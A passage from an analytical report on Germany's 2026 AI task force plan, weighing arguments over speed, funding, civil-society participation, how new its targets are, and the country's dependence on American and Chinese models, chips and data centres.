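If time is short, overlapping programmes are a reason for a task force, because the state pays for the same service more than once and firms lose months finding the right one. The November report sets the same targets for all sixteen ministries. The government defines an AI nation as a place where talent, capital, research, computing capacity and entrepreneurial initiative come together. Five ministries could each work on one of these and still miss the goal, so the government has a reasonable case that somebody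 should look at them together.

#### Merz on speed and human values

Merz was more cautious at the summit than this argument might suggest. The Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Shake Hands mit Maschine* (2026) reports that he shook hands with a humanoid robot and warned that people had to stay at the centre. He said Germany was in the middle of an epochal change that would shift power and resources on a huge scale. Politics had to respond calmly and according to its values, he said, and it followed the rhythm of human life. *Merz* (2026), a news story on the speech, adds that he did not think the speed of AI justified haste regardless of the consequences.

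But Merz also wanted Germany and Europe to move faster, and dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung wirbt für Tempo im KI-Wettlauf* (2026) led with that appeal. The two messages are compatible if Merz wants quick permits and investment but careful decisions about people's lives. He does not say what should happen when speed and care conflict, for instance when a faster procedure gives those affected less time to object.

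Accounts of the speech differ on its main message. Kerl's article *Merz* (2026), on the CDU's website, presents human values as the central message. Leisegang heard a speech full of hope in technology, with only a short pause for thought.

#### Wildberger's Team Yes and Team No

Digital minister Karsten Wildberger put the case for speed more bluntly. In his keynote on the second day, he divided the German debate into "Team Ja" (Team Yes) and "Team Nein" (Team No) and invited everyone to join Team Yes. According to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, Team Yes believes that Germany needs AI to secure prosperity, growth, sovereignty and democracy and to assert its own values, and that this requires mastering the technology itself. Team Yes therefore wants Germany to accelerate now, so that it has a chance to take care of everything else later.

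This argument is stronger than the team names suggest, because its premise is that protecting democracy requires mastery of AI, not that growth matters more than democracy. Suppose Germany bought all its advanced models abroad and then passed strict rules on how they may treat users. If the suppliers chose to leave the market rather than comply, the government would have to give up either the rules or the models. It would be in a much better position to insist on the rules if it had a capable supplier at home.

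The keynote was also harsh about sceptics. Menhard (2026), in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission*, an article for the Catholic news agency KNA, writes that Wildberger places in Team No anyone who points to the risks of AI or asks whether it really does what its makers promise. She reports that he wants large-scale deregulation, a clear strategy for securing computing power, and investment above all in AI for the public sector. Leisegang paraphrases him as saying that "only if we embrace AI" will Germany manage its "comeback". Menhard, Leisegang and the Zentrum all criticise the minister's approach, and he would probably describe Team No more kindly. Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026) presents him as wanting both speed and trust, and wanting to bring people along.

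### More money and a state that buys

Someone can accept the government's argument and still find the plan inadequate. If the country's prosperity depends on AI and the time to act runs out in 2028, it seems strange that the plan includes no funding decision.

On 1 July 2026, the day the task force's existence became public and before it had met, the Greens called for €100 billion of investment in AI. Spread evenly until the end of 2030, that would be about €22 billion a year, more than five times what private investors put into AI in Germany in 2025. The Greens made this demand four months before the report, so it offers a benchmark for the plan rather than an assessment of it.

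#### The commission on competition and AI

The Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz's *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026), which appeared in April, makes the most detailed case for a bigger effort. The government had asked the commission, which worked at the Economy Ministry, for advice. Its 14 members included managers from Siemens, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, founders, investors and professors. Its three chairs were the competition lawyer Rupprecht Podszun, Rolf Schumann of the Schwarz retail group's digital division and the AI entrepreneur Sebastian Thrun. Reiche called the commission's recommendations a mandate for the government to act.

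The first recommendation is for the state to become an *Ankerkunde* (anchor customer), a large and reliable first buyer. The federal government, the Länder, municipalities and state-owned companies would pool their demand and guarantee to use European AI infrastructure that meets European standards.

The idea addresses a financing problem for data centres. An operator has to pay for the building, the chips and the grid connection long before customers start paying. Lenders want to know who will rent the capacity, and a new European provider struggles to show them as long as customers can stay with a large American one. If public bodies commit to buying a certain amount for several years, the operator can show the bank a secure income and build on a larger scale. Larger facilities can offer lower prices, which may also attract private customers. The state also gets a service it needs in return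 for its money, unlike with an ordinary subsidy.

Acting as anchor customers would require much more of public authorities than the task force's target does. According to dpa, the one AI application that an authority needs under the target has to serve its core tasks, but it could be an American product. An anchor customer would have to commit part of its budget to European suppliers. Most public offices in Germany belong to the Länder and municipalities, which the federal government cannot order to join.

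The commission's other proposals show the scale it had in mind:

| Proposal | Size | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| State fund, "Deutsches Zukunftskapital" | About €300 billion for 2026 to 2035 | Strategic fields of the future, together with private investors |
| Share of defence spending | At least 10%, or about €15 billion in 2029 | AI and other disruptive technologies |
| Federal budget as a whole | No fixed sum | AI as a part of every ministry's spending |

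The fund would follow the examples of Norway and Singapore and have an independent supervisory board and investment committee. It would have an average of €30 billion a year over ten years, to be split between AI and other fields. The defence figure is based on a planned defence budget of €152 billion in 2029. The commission also thinks that every ministry should include AI in its spending, rather than AI being a separate item in the federal budget, because the technology affects everything. This differs from the Greens' approach of naming a single large sum.

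Besides more spending, the commission wants Germany to build capacity step by step as demand grows, and it expects the gigafactories to pay for themselves in the long run. It also warns that data centres alone do not make a country sovereign. Universities and small firms can do little with the chips without software that makes them easy to use, so the commission wants that software developed at the same time.

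It agrees with the task force that fragmentation is a problem, but its criticism extends beyond the ministries to rules, funding instruments and strategies across Germany and the EU. It also calls for the federal government, the Länder and the municipalities to stop competing with one another. From this perspective, a task force of federal state secretaries addresses only the federal part of the problem.

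Some members' employers would benefit from the proposals. Schwarz and Deutsche Telekom sell cloud services and could expect orders from a state that buys European. That is a good reason to ask what a guarantee would cost taxpayers if the European offer were worse or more expensive, though it does not make the reasoning wrong. The commission itself demands infrastructure that is technologically competitive and attractively priced.

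#### How much computing power would be enough

Whether the plan is too small depends on the goal. In a submission on the government's data centre strategy, Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer of the think tank KIRA calculate how much computing power Germany would need by the end of 2028 for three levels of ambition. They measure it in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Ambition | H100 equivalents | Electrical power for IT |
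|---|---|---|
| Use AI in some areas | 850,000 | 0.8 gigawatts |
| Use AI in all areas | 3.4 million | 3.4 gigawatts |
| Use AI in all areas and train German frontier models | 6 million | 5.9 gigawatts |

The most ambitious option needs about seven times as much computing power as the most modest one. About half of the increase comes from using AI throughout the economy and administration, and the other half from training frontier models. By setting targets for companies, authorities and the population, the government has effectively chosen at least the middle option, if "use" means more than occasionally asking a chatbot a question. Its target for data centres is a percentage increase on 2025 rather than an amount based on what these users will need, and the target date is two years later.

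#### What business associations want

Bitkom had supported the general direction before the report came out. When the cabinet met for its retreat in late August, the association's president, Ralf Wintergerst, said it was right to focus on competitiveness, digital sovereignty and key technologies (Bitkom, 2026). He was talking about the retreat, but these are also main themes of the task force's report.

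Bitkom was much less satisfied with the pace. In October, 17 months after the coalition took office, it reviewed the government's digital projects in *Digitalpolitik* (2026). Work had begun on 59% of them, but only 14% were finished. Bitkom called on the government to speed up and set priorities. The plan, with 18 key measures and 46 indicators, probably covers too much to set priorities in the way Bitkom meant.

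In its July 2026 position paper, *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen*, Bitkom went further than the task force later did. It wants Germany to make preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI) a national priority. AGI is AI that equals or surpasses humans in all or nearly all cognitive abilities. Citing expert estimates and current trends, Bitkom considers it plausible, though not certain, that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. On that timetable, the government's targets for 2030 look modest. A country in which 55% of small and medium-sized firms use some form of AI could still be quite unprepared for systems that can do most office work by themselves.

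The 55% target for 2030 may not be very ambitious, since Bitkom's September 2026 survey already found 57% of firms using AI. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Bitkom's also covers large companies and the government may define use more strictly. Still, a target so close to the survey result makes it easier to argue that the government should aim higher.

For the first day of the summit, Bitkom published another survey, *Zum Digital-Gipfel* (2026), in which 96% of firms said they would prefer to use AI from Germany. Support for AI from the United States had fallen. An anchor customer would therefore not be going against what private buyers say they want, although companies may decide differently when they see the price.

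The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie writes that the measures fall short of what both civil society and business had expected, mainly because many were already planned and the new ones still lack money or legal force. As a digital rights organisation, it is a more reliable source on civil society's views than on those of business, so it is harder to tell how business received the task force's report itself.

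### Purpose and rules before speed

The critics whom Wildberger would put in Team No mostly reject the choice he offers. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie supports Germany's aim of relying less on a few American suppliers. Jutta Horstmann, who speaks for the Open Source Business Alliance, an association of open-source companies, told KNA that it was important for society to engage with AI and for politicians to steer it centrally. The critics object to moving faster before anyone has agreed on the goals.

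#### Why the order matters

The Zentrum responds to the minister by asking in which direction Germany should accelerate and whether it has to imitate the American model whatever the consequences. It also asks whether the technology could directly endanger other goals, and whether society should therefore set a framework for it from the start.

The question about other goals challenges the weakest point in Wildberger's argument, the assumption that Germany can deal with everything else later. The state could build AI first and distribute the benefits afterwards if AI only created wealth, but its use may also weaken privacy, spread false information or concentrate power in a few companies, and some of the damage done during the acceleration may be hard to undo.

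Horstmann's remarks on software give a practical reason to expect this. She points out that AI models are now deeply built into established applications, platforms and operating systems. An authority that has organised its work around such a package cannot easily remove the AI part when a problem appears three years later, so it is easiest to decide on conditions before the purchase.

Menhard also argues that AI, at best, speeds up existing processes along with all their mistakes. If a benefits office asks applicants for the same proof of income twice, an AI system could check both copies in seconds and make the office look more modern in the statistics, but asking only once would help applicants more. Menhard thinks the summit ignored the basic questions of whether AI is the right solution to a given technical problem and who benefits from using it. An indicator that counts authorities with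 an AI application can't be used to answer either question.

Leisegang argues that if politics should follow the rhythm of human life, as Chancellor Merz has said, it makes little sense to weaken data protection so that AI providers can train their models on personal data. Companies would benefit, above all the dominant ones from the United States and China, while ordinary people would lose some of their rights. The government would thus act against both of its stated aims, sovereignty and a focus on people. Leisegang also says Merz never explained how his faith in automated solutions fits with the errors and biases of language models.

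The expert commission disagrees with him on data protection, which it wants to simplify considerably. On other issues, the two sides are closer than Wildberger's teams would suggest. The commission wants strict enforcement of competition law against large digital companies and wants public bodies to prefer open-source software where it works equally well and makes economic sense. Horstmann goes further and believes only open-source models and applications can give users full control. Her association's members would gain from such a policy, much as cloud providers would gain from an anchor customer.

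#### Who took part

The critics also object to the task force's membership. The Zentrum says the plan contains many measures familiar from earlier coalition agreements and digital strategies because only ministries were on the task force. It calls the near-absence of EU laws from the report by far the biggest mystery. It also thinks the plan tries to satisfy both of Wildberger's teams at once.

The summit gave outside groups little chance to make up for this. According to Menhard, the organisers either did not invite civil society groups or moved them to side events. Leisegang also writes that civil society was largely missing and that the government apparently did not want it there. He argues that the effects of AI on the environment, work, education and consumers therefore received little or no attention. Nobody took up the shift of power and resources that Merz had mentioned in his speech.

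Kai Dittmann, head of policy at the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (Society for Civil Rights), which defends fundamental rights in court, told KNA that the summit was almost entirely about AI and gave too little space to other questions. People want to know how easily they can reach an authority online, whether it protects their privacy and whether they can find reliable information, he said. He added that the question of who benefits from AI should not be answered mainly "by CEOs on a state-funded stage".

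Dittmann's examples show that participation improves what the government knows, as well as being fair. Ministries know what they spend and companies know what they can sell, but neither is the best source on whether a person with little money and an old phone can apply for housing benefit. The government's other advisory bodies do not fill this gap. The steering committee of the chancellor's Strategy Group consists of people from science and business, and the commission on competition and AI had no member from a trade union, a consumer association or a digital rights group.

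Menhard reports no reply from the government to the complaint about invitations. Wildberger's wish to build trust and bring people along comes closest to one, but it is unlikely to satisfy the critics because it implies that the government has already chosen the goal. Horstmann wanted the summit to open a debate on what Germany should and should not use AI for, and on how to protect democracy, security, data and the environment from AI's harmful effects. She thinks insisting on more AI without such a debate only creates justified scepticism and fear.

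### Three questions of fact

Part of this dispute is about values, and no amount of evidence can settle how much privacy a given amount of growth is worth. But each side also relies on assumptions that one can check:

- **Does the plan add anything to what the ministries were already doing?** The government's case for coordination depends on new measures, money and commitments that hold when two ministries disagree. If these are missing, the people who call the plan too small are right even by the government's own standards.
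- **Can Germany become less dependent on American and Chinese AI, and how soon?** Wildberger's promise that mastery will secure self-determination assumes that it can. If German companies and authorities mainly use more American models, faster adoption could increase the dependence he wants to end.
- **Can the planned AI safety institute and EU law limit the harm while Germany accelerates?** If they can, it is less dangerous to leave other questions for later. If the institute stays small and the rules become weaker, the critics have a much stronger case for settling those questions first.

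## Whether the measures are new, funded and binding

The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie gives the harshest assessment of what the plan adds. It argues that the ministries have simply relabelled (*umdeklariert*) many familiar measures as AI measures.

The charge that the measures are not new is largely correct, but the task force's first step was to list measures already under way, according to Unternehmen-Heute's summary of the July letter, so the report was naturally going to contain many of them. The charge is a stronger criticism of how the government presented the report. It published the report as its response to a window that would soon close, yet most of the measures date from before it had declared that urgency.

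### Old measures and new ones

Many of the measures' predecessors are in the AI roadmap of May 2026, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz Technologie-Roadmap* (2026). The table below sorts the measures that the Zentrum names, along with two other parts of the plan. The Zentrum's list mixes key measures with smaller ones, so the table's proportions apply only roughly to the 18 key measures.

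| Measure | Earlier source | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI gigafactories | Coalition agreement; roadmap, with operations from early 2028 | Already planned |
| IPCEI programmes | Roadmap, one for industrial AI and one for distributed computing | Already planned |
| Data spaces | Roadmap milestone for 2030 | Already planned |
| Smaller funding programmes | Roadmap, with many of this kind | Already planned |
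| Simpler immigration for skilled workers | Strategy for skilled workers, under revision in May | Already planned |
| More chip suppliers | Existing plans of the ministries, according to the Zentrum | Already planned |
| Plattform Industrie 4.0 | Existing network | Already running |
| EU cybersecurity laws | EU law | Compulsory anyway |
| Data centre strategy | The strategy itself, finished by May | Extended by a time limit of 2.5 years |
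| Partnerships with other countries | Roadmap, with seven partners as examples | Extended, with France and Canada singled out |
| AI safety institute | National Security Council decision of 8 June | Extended, with all ministries behind its expansion |
| Strategy for frontier AI models | Roadmap, in part | Partly new |
| Quarterly meetings of state secretaries | None | New |

The name had a predecessor in AI NATION, an initiative under the Hightech Agenda through which the government supports university spin-offs, with hubs in Berlin, Munich and Darmstadt. The specialisation in industrial models, robotics and industrial data, which Grams IT considers the plan's good idea, also had predecessors. In May the government had already announced a "robotics booster", a European project on sharing data between companies, and large projects in which developers and users build models for particular industries.

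The extensions are small but useful. In its data centre strategy, printed by the Bundestag, the government had promised to speed up permits, improve access to the electricity grid and aim for competitive power prices. An operator could not hold anyone to a promise of faster permits, but operators and journalists can check whether a limit of two and a half years is met. On partnerships, the dpa story in the Pforzheimer Zeitung mentions France and Canada as countries with which Germany wants to strengthen alternatives to the large AI models, which is more specific than the roadmap's general aim of expanding cooperation with a list of partners.

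The most substantial addition is the strategy for frontier models, although three of its four lines build on the roadmap:

- European models as a fallback follow from the plans to provide a powerful model in Germany by 2027 and to help develop one of the next leading models by 2030.
- Specialised models for industry follow from the plan for at least three such systems by 2029.
- Research into new kinds of models follows from a planned competition for frontier laboratories with unconventional designs.

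The remaining line, secure access to the world's best models, had no milestone in May. The Zentrum sees it as a sign that the government still firmly counts on American suppliers.

### How the targets changed between May and November

The government kept two prominent numbers from the roadmap: a tenth of economic output based on AI, and at least four times as much AI computing capacity. It missed an opportunity to clarify the first, whose meaning was still unsettled. In the roadmap, the Research Ministry cites estimates of AI's potential in Germany that range from a market of €53 billion in 2032 to €440 billion of gross value added in 2034. German output is about €4.5 trillion a year, so a tenth is roughly €450 billion.

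On the strict reading, which counts only the extra value created by AI, Germany would have to achieve by 2030 about as much as would be possible in 2034 under the most optimistic of these estimates. On the broad reading, the target would be almost impossible to miss if the ministry is right that practically every job in Germany will have a connection to AI by 2030.

Wide use of AI can produce far less value than predicted. Bitkom (2025) put the potential of generative AI at €330 billion of gross value added if half of the companies in Germany used AI. In Bitkom's survey of September 2026, 57% of companies used it. Yet growth is still weak enough that the government hopes AI will revive it, so the economy has plainly not gained anything like €330 billion so far.

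The government's wording on small and medium-sized firms has become looser. In May it wanted more than half of those in manufacturing to use AI in their core processes by 2029. In November it set a target of 55% of all small and medium-sized firms by 2030, and neither Grams IT nor dpa mentions core processes. A toolmaker that uses AI only in its office would not have counted towards the May target but might count towards the new one. The new target also covers more of the economy, including shops, builders and consultancies, some of which may be harder to reach than factories.

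The target for frontier laboratories moved in a similar direction. In the roadmap, the government planned to build at least three European laboratories by 2028, and listed the private capital they raise as a second indicator. The November target is for Germany to have a part in at least three by 2030. The government could meet both targets if the laboratories open in 2028 and are still running in 2030, but it could also miss the 2028 date and still claim to be on course for 2030.

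#### Three or four times as many start-ups

The target for the number of AI start-ups is the only one that appears to have been openly cut. In the roadmap, the government aimed for 4,000 by 2030, four times as many as in 2025. In November, dpa reported that the number was supposed to triple. The ministry's leaflet on the roadmap, BMFTR's *Künstliche Intelligenz Technologie Roadmap* (2026), also gives the fourfold figure, so a misprint in the roadmap is unlikely.

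The two numbers in the roadmap imply a starting point of about 1,000 start-ups, so tripling would give 3,000, which is 1,000 fewer than planned in May. The annual growth needed would fall from about 32% to about 25%.

The government expressed its fourfold target for data centres as growth of 300%, which people often misread as three times as much. If officials rewrote the target for start-ups in the same way, a reporter working quickly from a long document could easily have mistaken it for a tripling.

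The figures could also be consistent if they use different baselines. If the number of AI start-ups had grown by a third since 2025, to about 1,330, tripling it would give the same 4,000.

The Economy, Research and Digital ministries may actually have lowered the target, since they loosened the wording on firms and laboratories. But they had little reason to do so after a record year for start-ups, and they would have had to explain why they were giving up a goal they had published in May. A misreading is therefore somewhat more likely than a cut.

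How AI start-ups are counted matters more than the choice between three and four. If the 27% share of AI start-ups that Economy minister Reiche cited refers to the more than 3,500 firms founded in 2025, about 950 AI start-ups were founded that year. This is close to the roadmap's starting figure of 1,000, which may therefore refer to firms founded in a year. In that case, a target of 4,000 would require more new AI start-ups in 2030 than there were new start-ups of all kinds in 2025. If 1,000 was instead the total number of existing AI start-ups, the total could reach 4,000 in a little over three years at the 2025 founding rate, as long as few of the firms failed.

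### A plan without prices

According to Grams IT, the government expressly states on page 10 of the report that the targets, indicators and measures do not justify any funding decisions or prejudge any budget procedure. ZfK, a trade paper for municipal utilities, summed this up in a headline about 18 measures without a price tag.

In a footnote to the roadmap, the government made every measure conditional on the budget having money for it and the constitution allowing the federal government to pay for it. The constitutional condition matters because the federal government may generally finance only its own tasks, and schools, for instance, are the responsibility of the Länder. Ministries routinely add such reservations about money, because only parliament can grant it.

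The lack of cost estimates is a bigger problem than the reservation. A ministry can estimate what a measure would cost without promising to pay for it. With 18 estimates, the state secretaries could see which measures they can afford together and which they would have to drop in a bad year. Without them, nobody can tell whether the plan would cost close to the €100 billion the Greens demanded or whether the ministries could fund most of it from their existing budgets.

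In a normal year, the cabinet adopts its draft of the next federal budget in the summer, and the Bundestag passes the budget in late November. The task force finished in the autumn, too late for the cabinet's draft of the 2027 budget, though parliament could still make changes and ministries can move some money within their own budgets. The first regular opportunity to fund a measure that needs a new budget line is the 2028 budget. The money would be available from January 2028, fourteen months after the report, when the 12 to 18 months that the government considers decisive would be nearly over.

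The federal government's existing plans for AI spending in 2027 are also hard to add up, because the money is spread across several ministries' budgets and the total depends on what counts as AI. A gigafactory clearly counts, but it is less clear whether to include a new IT system for an employment agency if only one component uses a language model, to sort incoming letters. After the stocktake, the government should be well placed to settle on a definition and publish a total, which would allow comparisons from year to year.

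#### The case for planning first

There is a reasonable case for agreeing on a plan before arguing about money. The state secretaries could not make promises on parliament's behalf. If every measure had needed a sum, the working groups would have spent their thirteen weeks on budget negotiations, and each ministry would have had an incentive to ask for as much as possible. Ministers can also cite a shared list of goals in later budget talks. The Behörden Spiegel's headline for Menzel's article suggests this reading by calling the report a work order.

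The argument for setting goals before funding is weaker because this is the government's second plan. Its earlier roadmap also set out goals, milestones and measures for AI without fixed funding, and the milestones were meant to be the starting point for federal funding plans. Six months later, the government published a second set of goals and again left the money for later. The cabinet's draft budget for 2028, due in the summer of 2027, will be the best test of the argument. New lines for the key measures would justify setting goals first, but without them the critics who call the plan a wish list will have been right.

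### Who has to carry it out

On page 10 the government also states that the plan places no requirements on the Länder and municipalities, although it needs contributions from all levels of the state to reach its targets. Grams IT takes this to mean that payment comes later and others do the work. That is a little unfair on the first point, since the federal government could not have bound the Länder in a report. But the reliance on other levels of government is a real problem, because local and regional authorities issue most of the permits for a data centre and will largely decide whether an operator gets from application to operation in two and a half years. The Länder also run the schools and universities that are supposed to produce AI talent.

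The November plan is a step back from the roadmap in involving the Länder, because they had no seat on the task force. Before publishing the roadmap, the government held talks with them and with partners from science and business in the spring of 2026. Of the roadmap's 17 milestones outside health care, 15 list the Länder among those responsible or as partners.

The federal ministries have agreed to the plan, but they face no penalty for ignoring it. According to Grams IT, the plan lacks money, binding force and somebody who is liable for the results. The measures that do bind the ministries have a separate legal basis. Germany has to implement EU cybersecurity laws whether or not a report on AI includes them, and the European Commission can take it to court if it does not. Measures with their own legal basis, staff and schedule will probably survive even if the next government dissolves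 the task force, which is an advantage of relabelling existing measures that critics overlook.

Binding rules are not enough either. The Onlinezugangsgesetz (Online Access Act) of 2017, one of the older projects that Grams IT recalls, obliged the federal government, the Länder and the municipalities to offer their services online by the end of 2022. The federal government added extra money, but the authorities still missed the deadline by a wide margin. A binding target for the use of AI in town halls might well have been missed too.

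### What happened to earlier AI strategies

Unlike the 2026 plan, the national AI strategy of 2018 came with a sum of money. The government promised about €3 billion by 2025, and in 2020 it raised this to €5 billion as part of its pandemic stimulus. Both figures were multi-year commitments, so neither shows what the ministries spent.

In its update of the strategy, the Bundesregierung (2020) described AI as a key technology with great potential for growth and productivity, much as the government did again in 2026. The 2020 government also wanted to strengthen safe and trustworthy AI and to involve civil society in developing and using AI for the common good. The task force fell short of that earlier standard for involving civil society.

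Funding did not solve the problem of coordination between ministries. In an August 2023 comment on an AI action plan by the Research Ministry, the KI Bundesverband (2023) said the ministries urgently needed to act together. It warned against spreading money thinly over many measures by single ministries. The association wanted the government to pool the funds for bottlenecks, above all computing infrastructure, and to support a few internationally known flagship projects. As a lobby for AI companies, it could expect its members to benefit from such projects, but its diagnosis was close to that of the July 2026 letter, which also called for pooled resources. In the three years between them, the ministries had continued to run their programmes largely separately.

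This record weakens the argument that the plan fails simply because it has no new money. The ministries had money after 2018 and still ended up with overlapping services. They could now merge some of these without new money, and combining two advice centres for small firms may even save some. In 2025 Bitkom sensibly suggested analysing the costs and effects of funding programmes and expanding the successful ones. The state secretaries could use the same method to find out which of the competing centres of the Economy, Research and Labour Ministries helps a firm most for a given sum, although the hard part would still be persuading a minister to give one up.

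Bitkom also defined success differently. The long version of its paper, *Deutschland zum KI-Hotspot machen* (2025), proposed that within four years 90% of companies should see clear added value in using AI and profit from it. This measure is subjective because it relies on companies' opinions of their own software, and an industry association has an interest in enthusiastic answers. But it is closer to what the government wants from AI than a measure of whether companies use it at all.

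The government has had its AI policy reviewed from outside before. The OECD (2024) compared Germany's AI sector with those of other countries and assessed progress on the national strategy. It drew on interviews with people from the German AI field, listed strengths and weaknesses, and recommended future policies. A similar review in 2028 would usefully supplement the quarterly meetings and leave the government time to change course before 2030.

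### AI in the federal government's own offices

The plan aims for at least 90% of federal authorities to use AI by 2030. This target is the fairest test of the plan, because the government can meet it without the Länder, private investors or a change in people's habits. According to dpa, an authority counts if it has at least one application for its core tasks, while Grams IT describes the requirement as at least one application in productive use.

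An AI tool can be in productive use without serving a ministry's core tasks, which are to prepare laws, run programmes and supervise agencies. If speechwriters rely on a chatbot in their normal work to draft the minister's speeches, it is in productive use, but writing speeches is hardly a core task. The same chatbot could serve a core task if officials used it to summarise thousands of comments on a draft law. To judge whether an authority has met the target, somebody would therefore have to look at what its staff do with the software as well as at its type.

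Counting authorities is also cruder than the two indicators the government chose in its May roadmap, which were the number of administrative services that use AI and the number of entries in the *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten*, a catalogue of AI applications for the public administration. The roadmap set no target value for either. The November target does have a value, so the government can miss it, but citizens would learn more about how much has changed from the number of services.

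In the May milestone, the government also wanted the administration to become an anchor customer for German and European AI, an idea that the commission on competition and AI had put first in April. The November target, as dpa and Grams IT report it, doesn't include this aim. The government may still pursue it, but would need a separate indicator to know whether it was succeeding.

How ambitious the 90% target is also depends on how many authorities already use AI for a core task. If three quarters do, the target requires little further effort, but if only a fifth do, the government has to bring AI into most of its agencies in four years, including small ones with few IT staff. The roadmap mentions an "Agentic AI Hub" for bringing AI into public authorities and a team of experts, commissioned by the joint IT council of the federal government and the Länder, that helps authorities reuse each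 other's AI solutions. Reuse could help small agencies a great deal, since they may not be able to afford to develop their own tools but could adopt ones that larger agencies have already tested.

The Digital Ministry is in a better position here than with most of the plan. It could use its say over federal IT spending to ask for the purpose and supplier of each larger AI purchase and keep a central list. At one of their first quarterly meetings, the state secretaries could each name the AI applications that the authorities under their ministry use and the core task each application serves. They would not need to wait for the 2028 budget or a yearly survey.

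## Whether Germany can depend less on American and Chinese AI

A central list of the AI that federal offices use would also show how far the government depends on foreign suppliers. An office needs a model, a data centre to run it and chips for the data centre, and each can come from a different country. A French model running on American chips in Hesse would make Germany less dependent than an American model on the same chips, but Germany would still rely on foreign suppliers.

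The government's frontier AI strategy deals mainly with models. It has four lines of action, which the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie describes in its assessment of the plan.

### Four lines of action on AI models

#### Access to the best foreign models

The government's first aim is "sovereign" access to the most capable models, which in late 2026 are American. A German company can get access in several ways, some much more secure than others. If it sends its requests to the supplier's servers abroad, the supplier can cut it off at any time. If the supplier runs a copy in a German data centre, the data stay in the country, but the supplier keeps control. The company is safe from being cut off completely only if it holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs them on machines it controls. The leading American companies rarely hand over the weights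 of their best models.

Good contracts can protect customers from sudden price rises, but they are little use against an export ban by the American government. To guard against a ban, Germany would need something that the United States does not want to lose. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP, 2025) recommends that Germany develop technologies the West cannot do without, from chips to cloud services, and also lead a European path for AI. Germany already has some leverage, because the optics company Zeiss makes the mirrors for the machines that produce the most advanced chips.

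Of the measures, partnerships with other countries come closest to supporting this position. They would succeed if German users got new models at the same time and on the same terms as American users, even during a trade dispute. Nobody can observe that before a dispute happens, so until then the contract terms are the best available evidence.

#### European models as a fallback

The second line is a set of capable models for emergencies, developed by European companies together with *Wertepartner* (partners that share Germany's values). The developers need chips, specialists, customers and a lot of money. ATHENE's *Cybernation Deutschland KI Roadmap*, a paper from a German research centre for cybersecurity, puts the cost of training one large base model at between €30 million and several hundred million. That figure is older, and the leading companies now spend more. It also covers only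 one model, and a fallback has to be renewed whenever the best models improve, or it soon becomes too weak to replace them.

The AI gigafactories could supply the chips, and the state could be one of the customers. Digital minister Wildberger said at the Digital Summit that the state should be an anchor customer for AI models, according to dasTECHNO's *Digital-Gipfel 2026* (2026), a news article that draws on the Handelsblatt newspaper. This aim from the May roadmap is therefore still government policy.

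A fallback model succeeds if an office can switch to it within days and continue its essential work. That is unlikely if nobody there has used it before, because staff would have to rewrite their instructions, retest the results and connect the new model to their files during a crisis. Authorities would therefore need to use a European model regularly for some of their ordinary work, even if it is somewhat worse.

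#### Specialised models for industry

The third line covers models for industries and tasks in which German companies have unique data and know-how. A manufacturer of milling machines may have twenty years of measurements of how its tools wear out. An American laboratory cannot find these on the internet, and the manufacturer has no reason to give them away.

The main obstacle is that a single company often has too little data. Competitors would have to pool theirs, which the planned data spaces are meant to make possible, and the European project on industrial AI could pay for part of the development. According to the Hightech Agenda Deutschland roadmap, the government wants to establish Germany as a supplier of AI products and substantially increase the number of these products by 2030. Sales abroad would be a better sign of success than the number of products, since foreign customers would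 not buy a German model out of patriotism.

Specialised models do not necessarily reduce dependence on general ones. EFI's *Jahresgutachten 2026* (2026), the annual report of the government's expert commission on research and innovation, distinguishes base models, which serve as a foundation technology, from specialised models for particular fields. Developers often make specialised models by training base models further. If the milling machine company adapts an American model that it can reach only through the supplier's servers, it depends on that supplier as much as before, whereas if it has downloaded the model's weights, it can at least keep what it has built.

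#### New kinds of AI and chips

Under the fourth line, the government wants to support research into different designs for AI models and chips. The plan calls this "leapfrogging", meaning that Germany would skip a stage in which others are far ahead and lead in the next one. This requires long-term funding and a willingness to pay for projects that fail. The May roadmap's competition for laboratories with unconventional designs directly supports this approach.

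This line of work would cost the least to start and is the least likely to show results by 2030. It could also bring the largest benefit, for example if researchers developed a chip that needs a tenth of the electricity. But once researchers publish a new design, a richer American or Chinese company can copy it and train a much larger model with it. To succeed, the inventors would also have to be able to build the product at full scale in Europe.

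### How large the gap is

Grams IT calculated that private AI investment is 73 times as high in the United States as in Germany, which means American investors spend in five days what German investors spend in a year.

Bitkom's *KI-Boom treibt Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026) puts investment in German data centres at a record €23.5 billion in 2026, 57% more than the year before. That implies about €15 billion in 2025, several times the $3.9 billion of private AI investment, so the smaller figure cannot include most data centres. Germany evidently attracts money for buildings and chips much more easily than for companies that develop AI.

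Germany has more than 2,000 data centres and leads Europe in computing capacity, according to the Digital Ministry. But Europe as a whole is falling behind. By 2035, the United States will have four times Europe's data centre capacity and China almost two and a half times, according to a Bitkom study reported in BRF Nachrichten's *USA und China bauen viel mehr Rechenzentren als Europa*. In *KI treibt weltweite Rechenzentrumskapazität bis 2035 auf das Vierfache*, the consultancy Roland Berger also expects Europe's share to shrink, while the world total quadruples to as much as 340 gigawatts.

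On these forecasts, Germany would slightly increase its share of the world's computing capacity if it met its own target, but it would remain far behind the leaders. Doubling capacity in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while the world's capacity would grow by roughly 15% a year if it took a decade to quadruple.

Foreign cloud companies also own part of the data-centre capacity in Germany. Euronews' *Deutschlands Rechenzentren* (2026) questions in its headline whether Europe's number one is really independent. dasTECHNO mentions that Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider, is expanding its data centres in the country. Its investment helps Germany reach the 2030 target but also makes the country more dependent on China.

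The gap is hardest to close in the models themselves. No European general-purpose model matches the best American ones in late 2026, and the strongest models with downloadable weights are Chinese. The May roadmap sets dates of 2027 for a powerful model and 2030 for a leading one. Until then, the fallback would be clearly worse than the models it is meant to replace.

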